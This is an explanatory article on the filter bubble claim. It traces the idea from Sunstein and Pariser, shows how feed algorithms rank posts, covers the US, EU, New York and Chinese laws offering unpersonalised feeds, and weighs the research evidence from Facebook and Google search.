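# Laws built on disputed claims about algorithms, and what they teach about AI risk

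## What is a filter bubble, and what was it said to do?

A filter bubble is a narrowed range of information that an algorithm produces by personalising what a user sees. The term comes from the American political organiser Eli Pariser, whose book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) described how Google and Facebook had begun to tailor search results and news to each person. Over the next decade the idea grew into the broad claim that personalised feeds surround people with views like their own, and so push a country's two political sides further apart. The media scholar Axel Bruns, in *Filter Bubble*, finds the phrase in settings ranging from chat among friends to Barack Obama's farewell speech as president. Lawmakers took up the claim while researchers still disagreed about how much of it was true.

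Lawmakers now face a similar situation with claims about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The mechanism is plausible, the evidence is incomplete, and waiting may itself do harm. The filter bubble is the older case, and researchers have studied it for more than a decade.

### How a feed algorithm orders posts

A feed algorithm is software that chooses and orders the posts a user sees, usually by predicting what the user will engage with. Engagement is any action the platform can record, such as liking a post, replying to it or lingering over it. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without making predictions.

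Meta, which owns Facebook, says the feed starts with an inventory of all the new or newly active posts a user could see on opening the app. According to its *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model cuts this inventory to about 500 posts. Other models then predict what the user will find relevant and valuable, and the system scores and sorts the posts. Regardless of the user's tastes, it also reduces the spread of posts it classes as problematic and breaks up runs of the same format, so that nobody gets several videos in a row.

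X, formerly Twitter, has published more of the detail. It released code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, as the trade publication PPC Land reported in *X exposes algorithm secrets*. The documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, describes a model that takes posts both from followed accounts and from the platform at large, and predicts how likely the user is to engage with each. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists 15 actions that the model predicts, among them liking, replying and reposting, but also blocking, muting and reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

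score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform attaches to it. The weights express much of the platform's policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that a predicted "not interested" response had a large weight in Twitter's earlier formula, and that platforms change their weights often. A study of a feed therefore describes that feed as it was at the time.

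To compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, imagine a user, Maya, who follows ten accounts, each with one new post. Suppose the ranked feed scores each post by taking the predicted percentage chance that she will like it, adding five times the chance that she will reply, and subtracting ten times the chance that she will hide it.

| Chronological place | Post | Like % | Reply % | Hide % | Score | Ranked place |
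|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City council: bus timetable | 2 | 0 | 1 | −8 | 9 |
| 2 | Conservative cousin on taxes | 3 | 2 | 2 | −7 | 8 |
| 3 | Local football result | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | Liberal columnist on taxes | 20 | 4 | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| 5 | Recipe | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | Colleague's new job | 25 | 6 | 0 | 55 | 3 |
| 7 | Conservative newspaper editorial | 1 | 1 | 3 | −24 | 10 |
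| 8 | Sister's holiday photo | 60 | 10 | 0 | 110 | 1 |
| 9 | Liberal friend, angry about taxes | 30 | 8 | 1 | 60 | 2 |
| 10 | Museum opening hours | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Maya reads five posts and closes the app. In the chronological feed, she sees one conservative post and one liberal post on taxes. In the ranked feed, she sees two liberal posts and no conservative one. The ranking formula has no term for politics, and all ten posts are still there if she scrolls. But suppose she likes to argue with her cousin, so the predicted chance that she replies to the cousin's post is 10% instead of 2%. That post then scores 33 and moves up to fifth place. Ranking by engagement can narrow or widen what a person sees, depending on what they do.

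### Where the claim came from

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, described the worry behind the filter bubble in his book *Republic.com* in 2001, before Facebook existed. He was mostly concerned with the filtering people do for themselves. His essay *Democracy and the Internet*, from the same year, described services that let customers assemble their own newscast or music station, and used the technologist Nicholas Negroponte's term for the end point of this personalization, the "Daily Me". Newspapers and evening broadcasts had shown people topics they hadn't chosen and given them shared experiences. Sunstein thought that a democracy needed both, and that a market where people could choose exactly what they saw would provide too little of either.

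Sunstein's evidence for harm came mainly from research on group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme in their views after discussing them. In *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, an excerpt from the book, he reports that researchers had found the effect in more than a dozen nations. For instance, moderately feminist women became more strongly feminist after talking together, and French citizens became more critical of American intentions over economic aid. He gives two explanations. Members of a group that leans one way hear more arguments for that side. They also want the group to think well of them, so they shift towards what they take to be its dominant view.

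All of this concerned groups in discussion. Sunstein applied it to the web by arguing that mere exposure to other people's positions is enough to produce the effect, so conservatives who visit conservative websites should polarise too. His evidence about what people did online consisted of examples, such as militia groups that recruited through their websites, and an observation that partisan sites very rarely linked to their opponents, for which the essay gives no figure. He did not estimate how many people used the web this way, and thought it sufficient that some did. He was also more cautious than many who later cited him. He pointed out that the antislavery and civil rights movements had drawn strength from like-minded discussion, and he doubted whether any policy response would be worthwhile.

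Sunstein published new editions in 2007 and 2017. According to *Pointing at the Wrong Villain* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, most of the text stayed the same, while the examples changed from websites to blogs and then to social media.

Pariser argued that software, rather than the user, now did the filtering. He dated the change to 4 December 2009, when Google announced that it would personalise search for everyone, using 57 signals such as location, browser and past searches. The result, he wrote, was "a unique universe of information for each of us". He thought this filter bubble differed from a partisan newspaper or cable channel in three ways: each person is alone in it, they do not choose to enter it, and they cannot see how it filters their information, because the company does not explain its guesses about them.

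Most of the evidence in Pariser's introduction comes from two stories. In spring 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he asked two friends to search Google for "BP". One got news of the spill and the other got investment information. The number of results also differed, at about 180 million and 139 million. The second story is about his own Facebook page. Pariser leans left but had befriended some conservatives to hear from them, and he noticed that their links had stopped appearing. He inferred that Facebook had registered how seldom he clicked on them. In Democracy Now!'s interview *Eli Pariser on the Filter Bubble*, he called this the starting point of his inquiry.

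Bruns complains that Pariser built the idea on a single anecdote, the BP search. That is slightly unfair, since Pariser also told a story about Facebook, but both are weak evidence. The two friends who searched for BP were both educated, left-leaning women in the Northeast, so politics probably doesn't explain why their results differed. Two searches are also too few to tell whether personal data, location or chance variation made the difference. The Facebook story is closer to the political claim, but it is only Pariser's impression of his own feed. Pariser was candid about the difficulty, reporting that Google's lead on personalised search told him it was nearly impossible to guess how the algorithms would shape any given user's experience.

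### Bubbles, chambers and rabbit holes

Writers often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" as synonyms, and the terms' originators added to the confusion. Bruns quotes a reviewer's remark that Sunstein never defines echo chambers. It is more useful to distinguish the two by cause. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whether because of their own choices or an algorithm, while a filter bubble requires an algorithm. If Maya unfollowed her cousin and the conservative newspaper, she could be in an echo chamber even with a chronological feed.

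A rabbit hole is a path, usually a series of recommendations, that leads a user step by step towards more extreme or more obsessive material. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) traces the phrase to the mid-1990s, when it was a metaphor for following one's own curiosity online. The paper also collects rival definitions of the filter bubble. Researchers have also measured it in different ways. One team measured how much of a person's news browsing went to sites of the opposite slant, while another averaged the political slant of the videos that YouTube recommended. The same person could be in a bubble by one measure but not the other.

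### Two kinds of polarisation

Polarisation has a similar problem, because the word can refer to feelings or to opinions. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Surveys usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60 degrees. Issue polarisation is the distance between people's opinions. Researchers measure it by asking people where they stand on questions such as taxes or immigration, often on a seven-point scale. They then compare the average positions of the two parties' supporters or count how many people choose the ends of the scale.

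Sablik (2017), in *Echo Chamber Dot Com*, mentions two other measures of polarisation: whether parents would object to a child marrying into the other party, and how differently the two parties talk in Congress. The marriage question is about feeling, while the speeches are evidence about politicians and only indirectly about voters. The review chapter *Social Media, Echo Chambers, and Political Polarization* attributes part of the disagreement between studies to such differences in what "polarisation" means.

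One kind of polarisation can occur without the other, since people may agree about taxes and still despise each other's party. Group polarisation, Sunstein's main evidence, is a shift in opinions. The popular claim about hostile camps is mostly about feelings, so it needs separate evidence.

### Four steps from feed to law

An argument for regulating feeds depends on four claims. The algorithm changes what people see (exposure), this changes their attitudes (attitude), the changes add up across a country (society), and the proposed rule would reverse them (remedy). Each of the first three claims can be true even if the next one is false.

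Even if Maya's feed buries her cousin's posts, her opinion of conservatives may not change, perhaps because she formed it years ago or skims past politics anyway. Pariser himself came to doubt the link between feeds and opinions. Interviewed for The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021), he called it a bit naive to have suggested that a liberal who saw more of Fox News would grow more sympathetic to conservatives. He said that liberals often see the most inflammatory items from Fox, which confirm their low opinion of the people who watch it. He kept his larger worry about platforms, but now thought they influenced people more by shaping relationships and communities than by selecting content.

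Even if an algorithm changes some users' attitudes, it may not polarise the country. An algorithm that widened the thermometer gap by 10 degrees for two users in every hundred, and did nothing to the rest, would raise the average by 0.2 degrees. Those few users might matter a great deal if they turned to violence, but that would not mean the whole public had been driven apart. Stray and colleagues criticise studies that jump from effects on individuals to effects on democracy. Comparing individual users can also miss effects on society. For example, publishers who write to suit the ranking algorithm may change what everybody reads, including people who never open the app.

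The remedy can fail even if all the earlier claims are true. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have let users switch to a feed without personalised ranking. Users might ignore the switch or follow only people they agree with, and changing the order of posts may not soften attitudes that hardened over ten years. Stray and colleagues describe a loop in which engagement affects what the software shows, which affects what people think, which affects what they engage with next. A platform's designers directly control only the first of those links. In 2001, Sunstein asked readers to separate whether a problem exists from what to do about it, and wrote that "dangers that cannot be alleviated continue to be dangers". A rule may also have other grounds, such as giving users more control, that don't depend on any of these claims.

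### Reading an experiment

Heavy users of a ranked feed may already differ from other people in age or political interest, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the feed's effect. A randomised experiment instead assigns people by chance to a changed feed or an unchanged one and compares the groups. With enough people, other differences are spread about evenly between them. Academics working with Meta used this method during the 2020 US election.

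In a hypothetical study of 2,000 volunteers, half get a chronological feed for two months while the rest keep the ranked one. At the end, the average thermometer gap is 49.5 degrees in the chronological group and 50 in the other, a drop of half a degree. Whether that is large depends on how much people's gaps differ to begin with, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD here is 25 degrees and the answers form a bell curve, about two thirds of people have gaps between 25 and 75. The drop is then 0.02 SD. Expressing effects in SDs allows comparison with studies that used other scales.

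Repeating the study with other volunteers would give a slightly different answer. The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that are plausible given a study's data. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, which comes from a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions. In this example, the interval runs from a fall of 2.7 degrees to a rise of 1.7.

Because that range includes zero, the experiment found no detectable effect, which is called a null result. This is evidence against a fall much larger than 2.7 degrees, or about 0.11 SD. It does not show that the effect is zero, since a true fall of 2 degrees would also fit the data. With 200,000 volunteers, the interval would be a tenth as wide, but the experiment would still only measure the effect of changing some people's feeds for two months while their friends, newspapers and politicians stayed on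 the old one.

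## How did the claim reach the law?

Legislators acted before the results of large experiments were available. Five US senators introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act on 1 November 2019, a year before academics and Meta ran their studies of the 2020 election. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, nine months before the first results of those studies came out. Both measures offer users a feed without personalised ranking. Their supporters gave several reasons, and polarisation was seldom the main one.

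### What the American bill requires

The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, now part of a larger bill called the Kids Online Safety Act, sorts algorithms by the data they use. In the text published by the U.S. Congress (2025), an "opaque algorithm" chooses or orders posts using data about a user that the user did not expressly provide for that purpose. An "input-transparent algorithm" uses no such data. It may use search terms, saved preferences, current location and the accounts a user follows, but not browsing history, past locations or purchases. Inferences about the user are also excluded, even if they are based on data the user gave freely.

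Under these rules, a platform could show Maya the liberal columnist's posts because she follows the columnist. But it could not conclude that she is a liberal and add posts from other liberals, or move her cousin's posts down because she rarely replies to them.

A platform with an opaque algorithm would have to tell users about it, first in a notice they can dismiss and then more fully in its terms and conditions. The terms would describe the algorithm's main inputs, how the platform collects or infers data about people, and what the algorithm optimises, such as time spent. The platform would also have to let users switch easily to an input-transparent algorithm at no extra charge. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would enforce both requirements.

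The name "input-transparent" is confusing, because platforms would not have to publish the formula for either kind of feed. The bill exempts trade secrets and confidential business information from disclosure, which the privacy group EPIC objected to in *Senators Propose Alternative to Opaque Algorithms*. An input-transparent feed would not have to be chronological. A platform could apparently rank posts from the accounts Maya follows by how many likes and replies they get from everyone, which might still favor the angriest posts. The switch would also not affect the echo chambers that people build for themselves.

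The earlier House bill, the U.S. Congress' *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2021), applied to search engines and content aggregators as well as social networks, but exempted small firms. The 2025 Senate text applies only to services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content. It therefore does not cover ordinary search engines, even though Pariser's best-known example was a pair of Google searches.

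### What its sponsors cited

The bill takes its name from Pariser's book, according to JD Supra's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Increase Internet Transparency and Consumer Control Over Content*. But the phrase "filter bubble" appears only in titles in the 2021 House and 2025 Senate texts. The definitions and duties do not mention politics, opinions or polarisation, so a court could apply every clause without deciding whether filter bubbles exist.

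*Thune, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Internet Platform Transparency* (2019), the sponsors' announcement from Sen. John Thune's office, contains seven statements of support, none of which cites a study. Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, said the bill was "about transparency and consumer control", and most of his co-sponsors spoke in similar terms. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee came closer to Pariser's theory. She argued that algorithms influence what people see first, "in turn shaping their worldview", which covers the theory's exposure and attitude steps. The broadest claims about society came from outside Congress. Pariser wrote that people needed "common ground and a common sense of the truth", and Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, wrote that "filter bubbles divide and conquer".

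Thune had held a hearing in June 2019, partly to inform the bill. In his opening remarks, published by his office as *Thune Presses Experts on Companies' Use of Technology* (2019), he relied on two press reports about YouTube. Bloomberg had reported that the company ignored internal warnings about toxic videos while it pursued engagement. The New York Times had reported that YouTube's recommendation system showed a video of children in a backyard pool to people who had watched sexual content. Both allegations were serious, but neither concerned political attitudes. On polarisation, Thune said only that "some have suggested" that filter bubbles may contribute to it.

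Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, thought the available evidence was useful but inadequate for studying the effects of algorithms on society. In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), he lists it as "representative sample sets, data scraping, and anecdotal evidence". He did not conclude that Congress should hold off. He argued that the platforms should be more transparent and more accountable, and compared them to drug companies whose medicines nobody else could test.

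Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made much stronger claims. He told the senators that competition for attention leads to "algorithmic extremism" and that recommendations drive 70% of YouTube's traffic. That figure measures how people arrive at videos, including cooking lessons and football highlights, and can't show whether anyone's politics changed. The panel of witnesses also included a Google director, the founder of a software company and a policy researcher from the AI Now Institute, but no political scientist.

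### From filter bubbles to child safety

The bill made little progress on its own. Thune reintroduced it in June 2021, and four House members from both parties proposed a nearly identical version that November (Hendrix, *Document*, 2021). The House version died after going to a subcommittee (LegiScan, *Filter Bubble Transparency Act*, 2021).

By then, Thune could cite a new witness, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked a large set of internal documents and testified to the Senate. Hendrix reports that Haugen told Thune that ranking by engagement can be dangerous and serves Facebook's business model. Her documents included material on politics and company research on Instagram and teenage girls, so they supported more than one argument against feeds.

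The bill advanced once its supporters attached it to children's safety. A 2023 version of the Kids Online Safety Act included a filter bubble section, which AGORA, an archive of AI laws and bills, lists as *Kids Online Safety Act, Sec. 13 ("Filter Bubble Transparency")* (2023). The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved Sen. John Thune's measure in July 2023, the same month journals published the first results from the Meta experiments. A year later the full Senate passed it as part of a children's safety package, which Thune's office announced in *Thune Applauds Senate Passage of His Big Tech Transparency Bill* (2024). The vote was 91 to 3. The package died in the House, where leaders objected on free speech grounds.

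The committee approved the measure again on 5 August 2026, as part of the Kids Online Safety Act. Sen. Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who lead that bill, presented the vote as a victory for bereaved parents in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026), published by Blackburn's office. Sen. John Thune kept to his own argument that consumers deserve more transparency over how platforms "amplify or suppress content". His statement in *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (2026), published by his office, opens with the same sentence making that argument that he had used in 2024.

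| Version | Who gets the choice | Default the law would require | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, 2019 | Users of large platforms | None | Transparency and consumer control |
| House bill, 2021 | Users of large platforms, including search engines | None | Freedom from manipulation through personal data |
| Senate Kids Online Safety Act, 2025 text | Users of any age, on platforms for user-generated content | None | Child safety for the package, transparency for this part |
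| House draft, November 2025 | Users under 18 | Unpersonalised feed | Child safety |

The Senate bill would therefore give adults a new switch, although its leading supporters defend it as protection for children. Evidence that feeds keep teenagers awake at night would not show that a 50-year-old needs a different feed. The case for protecting teenagers would also be no weaker if feeds left adults' politics unchanged.

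House members matched the remedy more closely to the reason for it. Their draft, the *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), kept the notice and the switch but limited them to minors, and made the unpersonalised feed the default. On 29 June 2026 the House passed a broader package, the KIDS Act. Its text (U.S. Congress, 2026) groups personalised recommendations with notifications, badges for frequent use and appearance-altering filters. According to Rep. Frank Pallone's office, platforms would have to "turn off personalized recommendation systems that drive user engagement". The concern here is how long children stay on a platform, regardless of how it affects their views.

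The chambers still disagree over a duty of care, which has little to do with filter bubbles. The Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not harm minors. The House omitted this duty, and Blackburn has ruled out accepting its version. In mid-August, The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* reported that the majority leader, who is now Thune himself, would decide whether the full Senate votes on the bill. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

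Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that Blackburn has worked with the White House on a package that would combine children's safety measures with a federal override of some state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said in Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) that there was no need to tie the children's bill to "bad AI policy". So a vote on the package may reveal little about what senators think of feeds.

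The justification a government chooses could still matter in court. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that the First Amendment may protect a platform's decisions about how to order content. A rule that restricts such speech without regard to its content may have to advance an important government interest, and must not burden much more speech than necessary. A rule that restricts no protected speech needs only a "reasonably conceivable state of facts" to support it. The analysis concerns the House package, but judges would presumably apply the same tests to Thune's switch. If the government defended the switch as a cure for polarisation, it might then have to prove a disputed claim. It could avoid this by arguing instead that the switch informs consumers or gives them a choice.

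### The European Union's second feed

The Digital Services Act is a broad law on illegal content, advertising and the design of online services. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Two of its articles resemble the two halves of Thune's bill. Article 27 requires platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to choose between them where the recommendations appear. Article 38 requires platforms above the 45 million threshold to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. In EU data protection law, profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests and behaviour.

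Articles 34 and 35 go beyond anything in Thune's bill. Article 34 requires the very large platforms to assess each year the systemic risks, or society-wide harms, arising from their services. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health, minors and people's well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems affect these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks, which can include changing the algorithm. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

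The polarisation claim fits best under "civic discourse". If Meta found that its feed was polarising Europeans, it would have to act. The article covers "actual or foreseeable" effects but does not state that feeds polarise people. It leaves the platforms to assess that each year. They have the best data, but also an obvious interest in a reassuring answer. Independent audits and researchers' access to data under Article 40 are meant to check their assessments.

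Articles 27 and 38 don't depend on the polarisation claim. Recital 70, the passage in the preamble that introduces the transparency duty, describes how recommender systems help people find information, amplify certain messages and stimulate online behaviour, but it does not mention filter bubbles. Someone who thinks filter bubbles are a myth could still want to know why a post appears and to be able to refuse profiling.

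The debate over the default setting also involved privacy. In February 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU's institutions on privacy, recommended that recommender systems not use profiling unless the user opts in, because services should protect personal data by default. The legislators rejected this and required only that services offer an alternative without profiling. The effect of Article 38 therefore depends on how many people look for the other feed and stay with it.

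That weakness led to the clearest court ruling on the subject so far. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the personalised feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app, even if they had chosen the alternative. On 2 October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to preserve the choice and make it easy to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that the Commission and EU regulators should decide such questions.

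The ruling came less than four weeks before a Dutch general election, and Bits of Freedom stressed voters' access to information. The court ruled on the narrower ground that the design interfered with users' freedom to choose, so it didn't need to decide whether the personalised feed had changed anyone's opinion. This meant the group could win its case with screenshots of the app. Proving a claim about polarisation would have required the kind of experiment that only Meta could easily run.

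The Commission's own cases have mostly concerned other harms. It opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024, citing the risk of addiction and "rabbit-hole effects" among children. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised feed. Its investigation of TikTok after Romania's 2024 presidential election does concern politics, but the concern is that outsiders manipulated the recommender system, not that the system isolates people by itself. The €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and barriers to researchers. In January 2026 the Commission widened its inquiry into X's recommender system, including the switch to one based on the company's AI model, Grok.

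### The same remedy in New York and China

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which the governor signed in June 2024, prohibits platforms from giving users under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines such a feed largely by its use of information about the user or the user's device, with some exceptions, including one for accounts the user has chosen to follow. This definition is close to Thune's distinction between opaque and input-transparent algorithms. His office said in 2019 that such ranking created a filter bubble, but five years later New York legislators cited it as a cause of compulsive use and poor mental health.

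China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to offer all users, including adults, either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or an easy way to turn recommendations off. Companies must also promote "mainstream" values and avoid designs that lead to addiction. In November 2024 the country's internet regulator began a campaign against "information cocoons", a term Sunstein used in *Infotopia* (2006). Chinese regulators named the filter bubble as a target more directly than the EU's law does. But Sunstein wanted citizens to meet opposing arguments, which is hardly the purpose of a rule about mainstream values.

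### Why mixed research did not slow the claim

The claim reached the law partly because most of these provisions did not depend on the research. A senator could vote for Thune's bill out of concern for privacy, consumer choice, children or political division. A study that undermined one of these reasons would not affect the others, and no senator had to say which one had decided their vote. This may help explain the unanimous committee votes, though that is an inference from the public statements.

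Suggestive timing was probably one reason the idea stayed popular. Facebook and Twitter grew during years in which Americans' dislike of the other party also grew, and the votes for Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016 left many people looking for an explanation. But the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, show the thermometer gap between the parties widening from the 1980s, well before social media feeds existed. At the 2019 hearing, Harris used a timing argument about a different harm. He told senators that the mental health of girls aged 10 to 14 had "shot up 170 percent" in eight years, presumably meaning mental health problems, and blamed social media. Two trends rising together are a reason to investigate whether one causes the other, but Harris presented them as proof.

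The metaphor helped too. "Filter bubble" names both a cause and an effect, so anyone who uses the phrase has already accepted that filtering encloses people. Thune's office wrote in 2019 that platforms would have to notify users that their service "creates a filter bubble", as if this were a technical property like file size. Users could switch to a "filter bubble-free" view. Even the soberly drafted Senate text uses the phrase "unmanipulated content" in a section heading, although its definitions concern only the data that a ranking system uses. This language is easy to document, but whether it changed any votes is conjecture.

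Leaked company documents gave the claim a different kind of support. In May 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, which found that 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from the company's recommendation tools. This was important evidence that outsiders could not have produced, but it bears mainly on exposure, and on recommendations of groups rather than the ranking of posts. It does not show how many of the people who joined already held extreme views, or how many would have found such a group anyway. Haugen's disclosures the next year gave Thune a witness with inside knowledge. The documents may have been more persuasive than published studies with null results because people tend to trust what a company wanted to hide, though there is no direct evidence that senators reasoned this way.

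The platforms' control of the data made the claim hard to refute. Researchers outside the companies could survey users or collect public posts, but they could not see what each person's feed had left out, and they could not change the ranking for a random sample of users without the company's help. In his remarks, Schatz held the companies responsible for the lack of good evidence and treated it as a reason to regulate them. That is a sound argument for transparency, but it does not support any particular theory about what the hidden data would show.

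Finally, people tend to think others are easier to fool than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, surveyed about 1,200 people in Britain and the United States. The best predictor of how much danger they saw in misinformation was the belief that other people, especially distant strangers, were more vulnerable to it than they were. Harris made a similar argument to the senators when he warned that feeds affect even those who don't use them, because "other people" come to believe conspiracy theories and then vote.

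He could be right, since a few misled voters can affect everyone. But the argument is hard to check from personal experience because it is always about other people. The survey was about misinformation and found a correlation, so applying it to feeds and legislators is a guess.

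## Do feeds narrow what people see?

In 2020, American Facebook users saw far more posts from their own political side than from the other. This imbalance could have come from the feed algorithm, from the friends, groups and pages users had chosen, or from both. To test the algorithm's effect, researchers need to compare what it showed people with what they would have seen without it.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured the feeds of all US adults who used Facebook at least monthly. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources without a clear leaning. About one in five users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Most of the content from like-minded sources was not about politics.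 For example, a wedding photo counted as like-minded if the friend who posted it leaned the same way as the user. News made up only 6.7% of the median user's feed.

An earlier study by the company's own researchers tried to isolate the algorithm's effect. In its summary, Facebook (2015) reported that ranking made the news people saw slightly more likely to match their political views, but that whom they befriended and what they clicked mattered more. The study covered only the minority of users who described themselves on Facebook as liberal or conservative.

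### Political news on Facebook

Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale as part of the academics' project with Meta. They had data on 208 million US adults whose political leaning Facebook could estimate, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The data ran from September 2020 to the start of February 2021 and covered about 640,000 links to political news on 35,000 websites.

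For each link, the researchers counted three audiences. The potential audience was everyone who could have seen the link in their feed, the exposed audience was everyone who saw it, and the engaged audience was everyone who then clicked, liked, commented or shared. The ranking algorithm influences which potential viewers see the link, and those who see it choose whether to engage.

The researchers then measured how much the news liberals saw differed from the news conservatives saw. Their segregation index runs from 0, when both sides use the same outlets equally, to 1, when the two sides see nothing in common. Suppose one news site has 80 conservative and 20 liberal readers, and another has the reverse. The average conservative reads a site whose audience is 68% conservative (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%), while the average liberal reads one whose audience is 32% conservative. The index is the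 difference, 0.36. On Facebook, the index for the political news people actually saw was about 0.35, roughly the same as in this example. The calculation left out people near the political centre.

Segregation rose between the potential and exposed audiences, and rose again among people who engaged. The first rise, which could indicate a filter bubble, depends on counting by website. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (Messing 2023), a letter to the journal Science, points out that a site such as YouTube carries material for both sides. If 50 conservatives watch one video there and 50 liberals watch another, the index is 0 for the site and 1 for the videos. When the researchers counted individual web pages instead, they found more segregation overall, but Messing saw no meaningful difference between the potential and exposed audiences. By this measure, Facebook was more divided than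 the headline figure implied, and the ranking algorithm contributed less to the division.

González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the average combines opposite effects, because ranking increased segregation for links that individual users and pages posted but reduced it for links posted in groups. They added that the cluster of news with an almost entirely conservative audience grew after ranking, whichever way they counted.

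Messing's argument about the overall effect is more convincing, since the original paper also warned that counting by website understates segregation. Messing is not neutral, having worked at Facebook and co-written the 2015 study, but anyone can check the point against the published figures. The reply does show that ranking affected particular kinds of post. The comparison also can't capture everything Facebook's software does. In a longer essay, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing notes that the company also recommends friends, pages and groups. Those recommendations help determine the potential audience, so other algorithms may have caused some of the segregation that existed before ranking.

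An experiment in the same project gives a more direct comparison. According to Iyer, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what participants saw in the ranked Facebook feed and 48.1% in a chronological one. Opposing sources also had a larger share of the ranked feed, at 20.7% against 18.7%. In both feeds, like-minded posts outnumbered opposing ones by about 2.6 to 1. Ranking therefore showed participants more from both political sides and less from the middle, which is not quite what Pariser described.

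Many more links had an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that conservatives outnumbered liberals in the audiences of 97% of the political news links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false. Such links were a very small share of the total, so most conservatives did not necessarily see much false news. Links from pages and groups also had more segregated audiences than links from individual users. Politics seems to matter more when people choose pages and groups than when they choose friends.

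### Search engines

Studies of Google have found little sign of political filter bubbles. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, used a browser extension to save the results pages seen by 276 volunteers around the 2018 US election and 459 around the 2020 election. They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table gives the gap between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

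| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Clicked in Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited in all browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in what Google showed people was about as wide as the one between the Washington Post and the New York Times. The gap in all their browsing was comparable to the one between Fox News and Breitbart, a site further to the right. Differences in age, other personal characteristics and search terms largely explained the small gap in search results. Google apparently showed people less partisan news than they chose for themselves. The study also has the weakness Messing identified, because it gives two opposed opinion columns in the same newspaper the same score.

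It isn't entirely settled whether search engines tailor results to a user's politics. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of searches about Israel and Palestine, notes that some early studies found no significant political personalisation, while newer ones suggest that a user's leaning can affect the results, especially in the box of top news stories. Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, used automated agents to search Google and Bing before the 2024 US election. Both engines favoured left-leaning outlets, though how strongly differed between searches about Democrats and those about Republicans. This lean may be a problem, but it does not put each person in a separate bubble if everyone who types the same words gets the same results.

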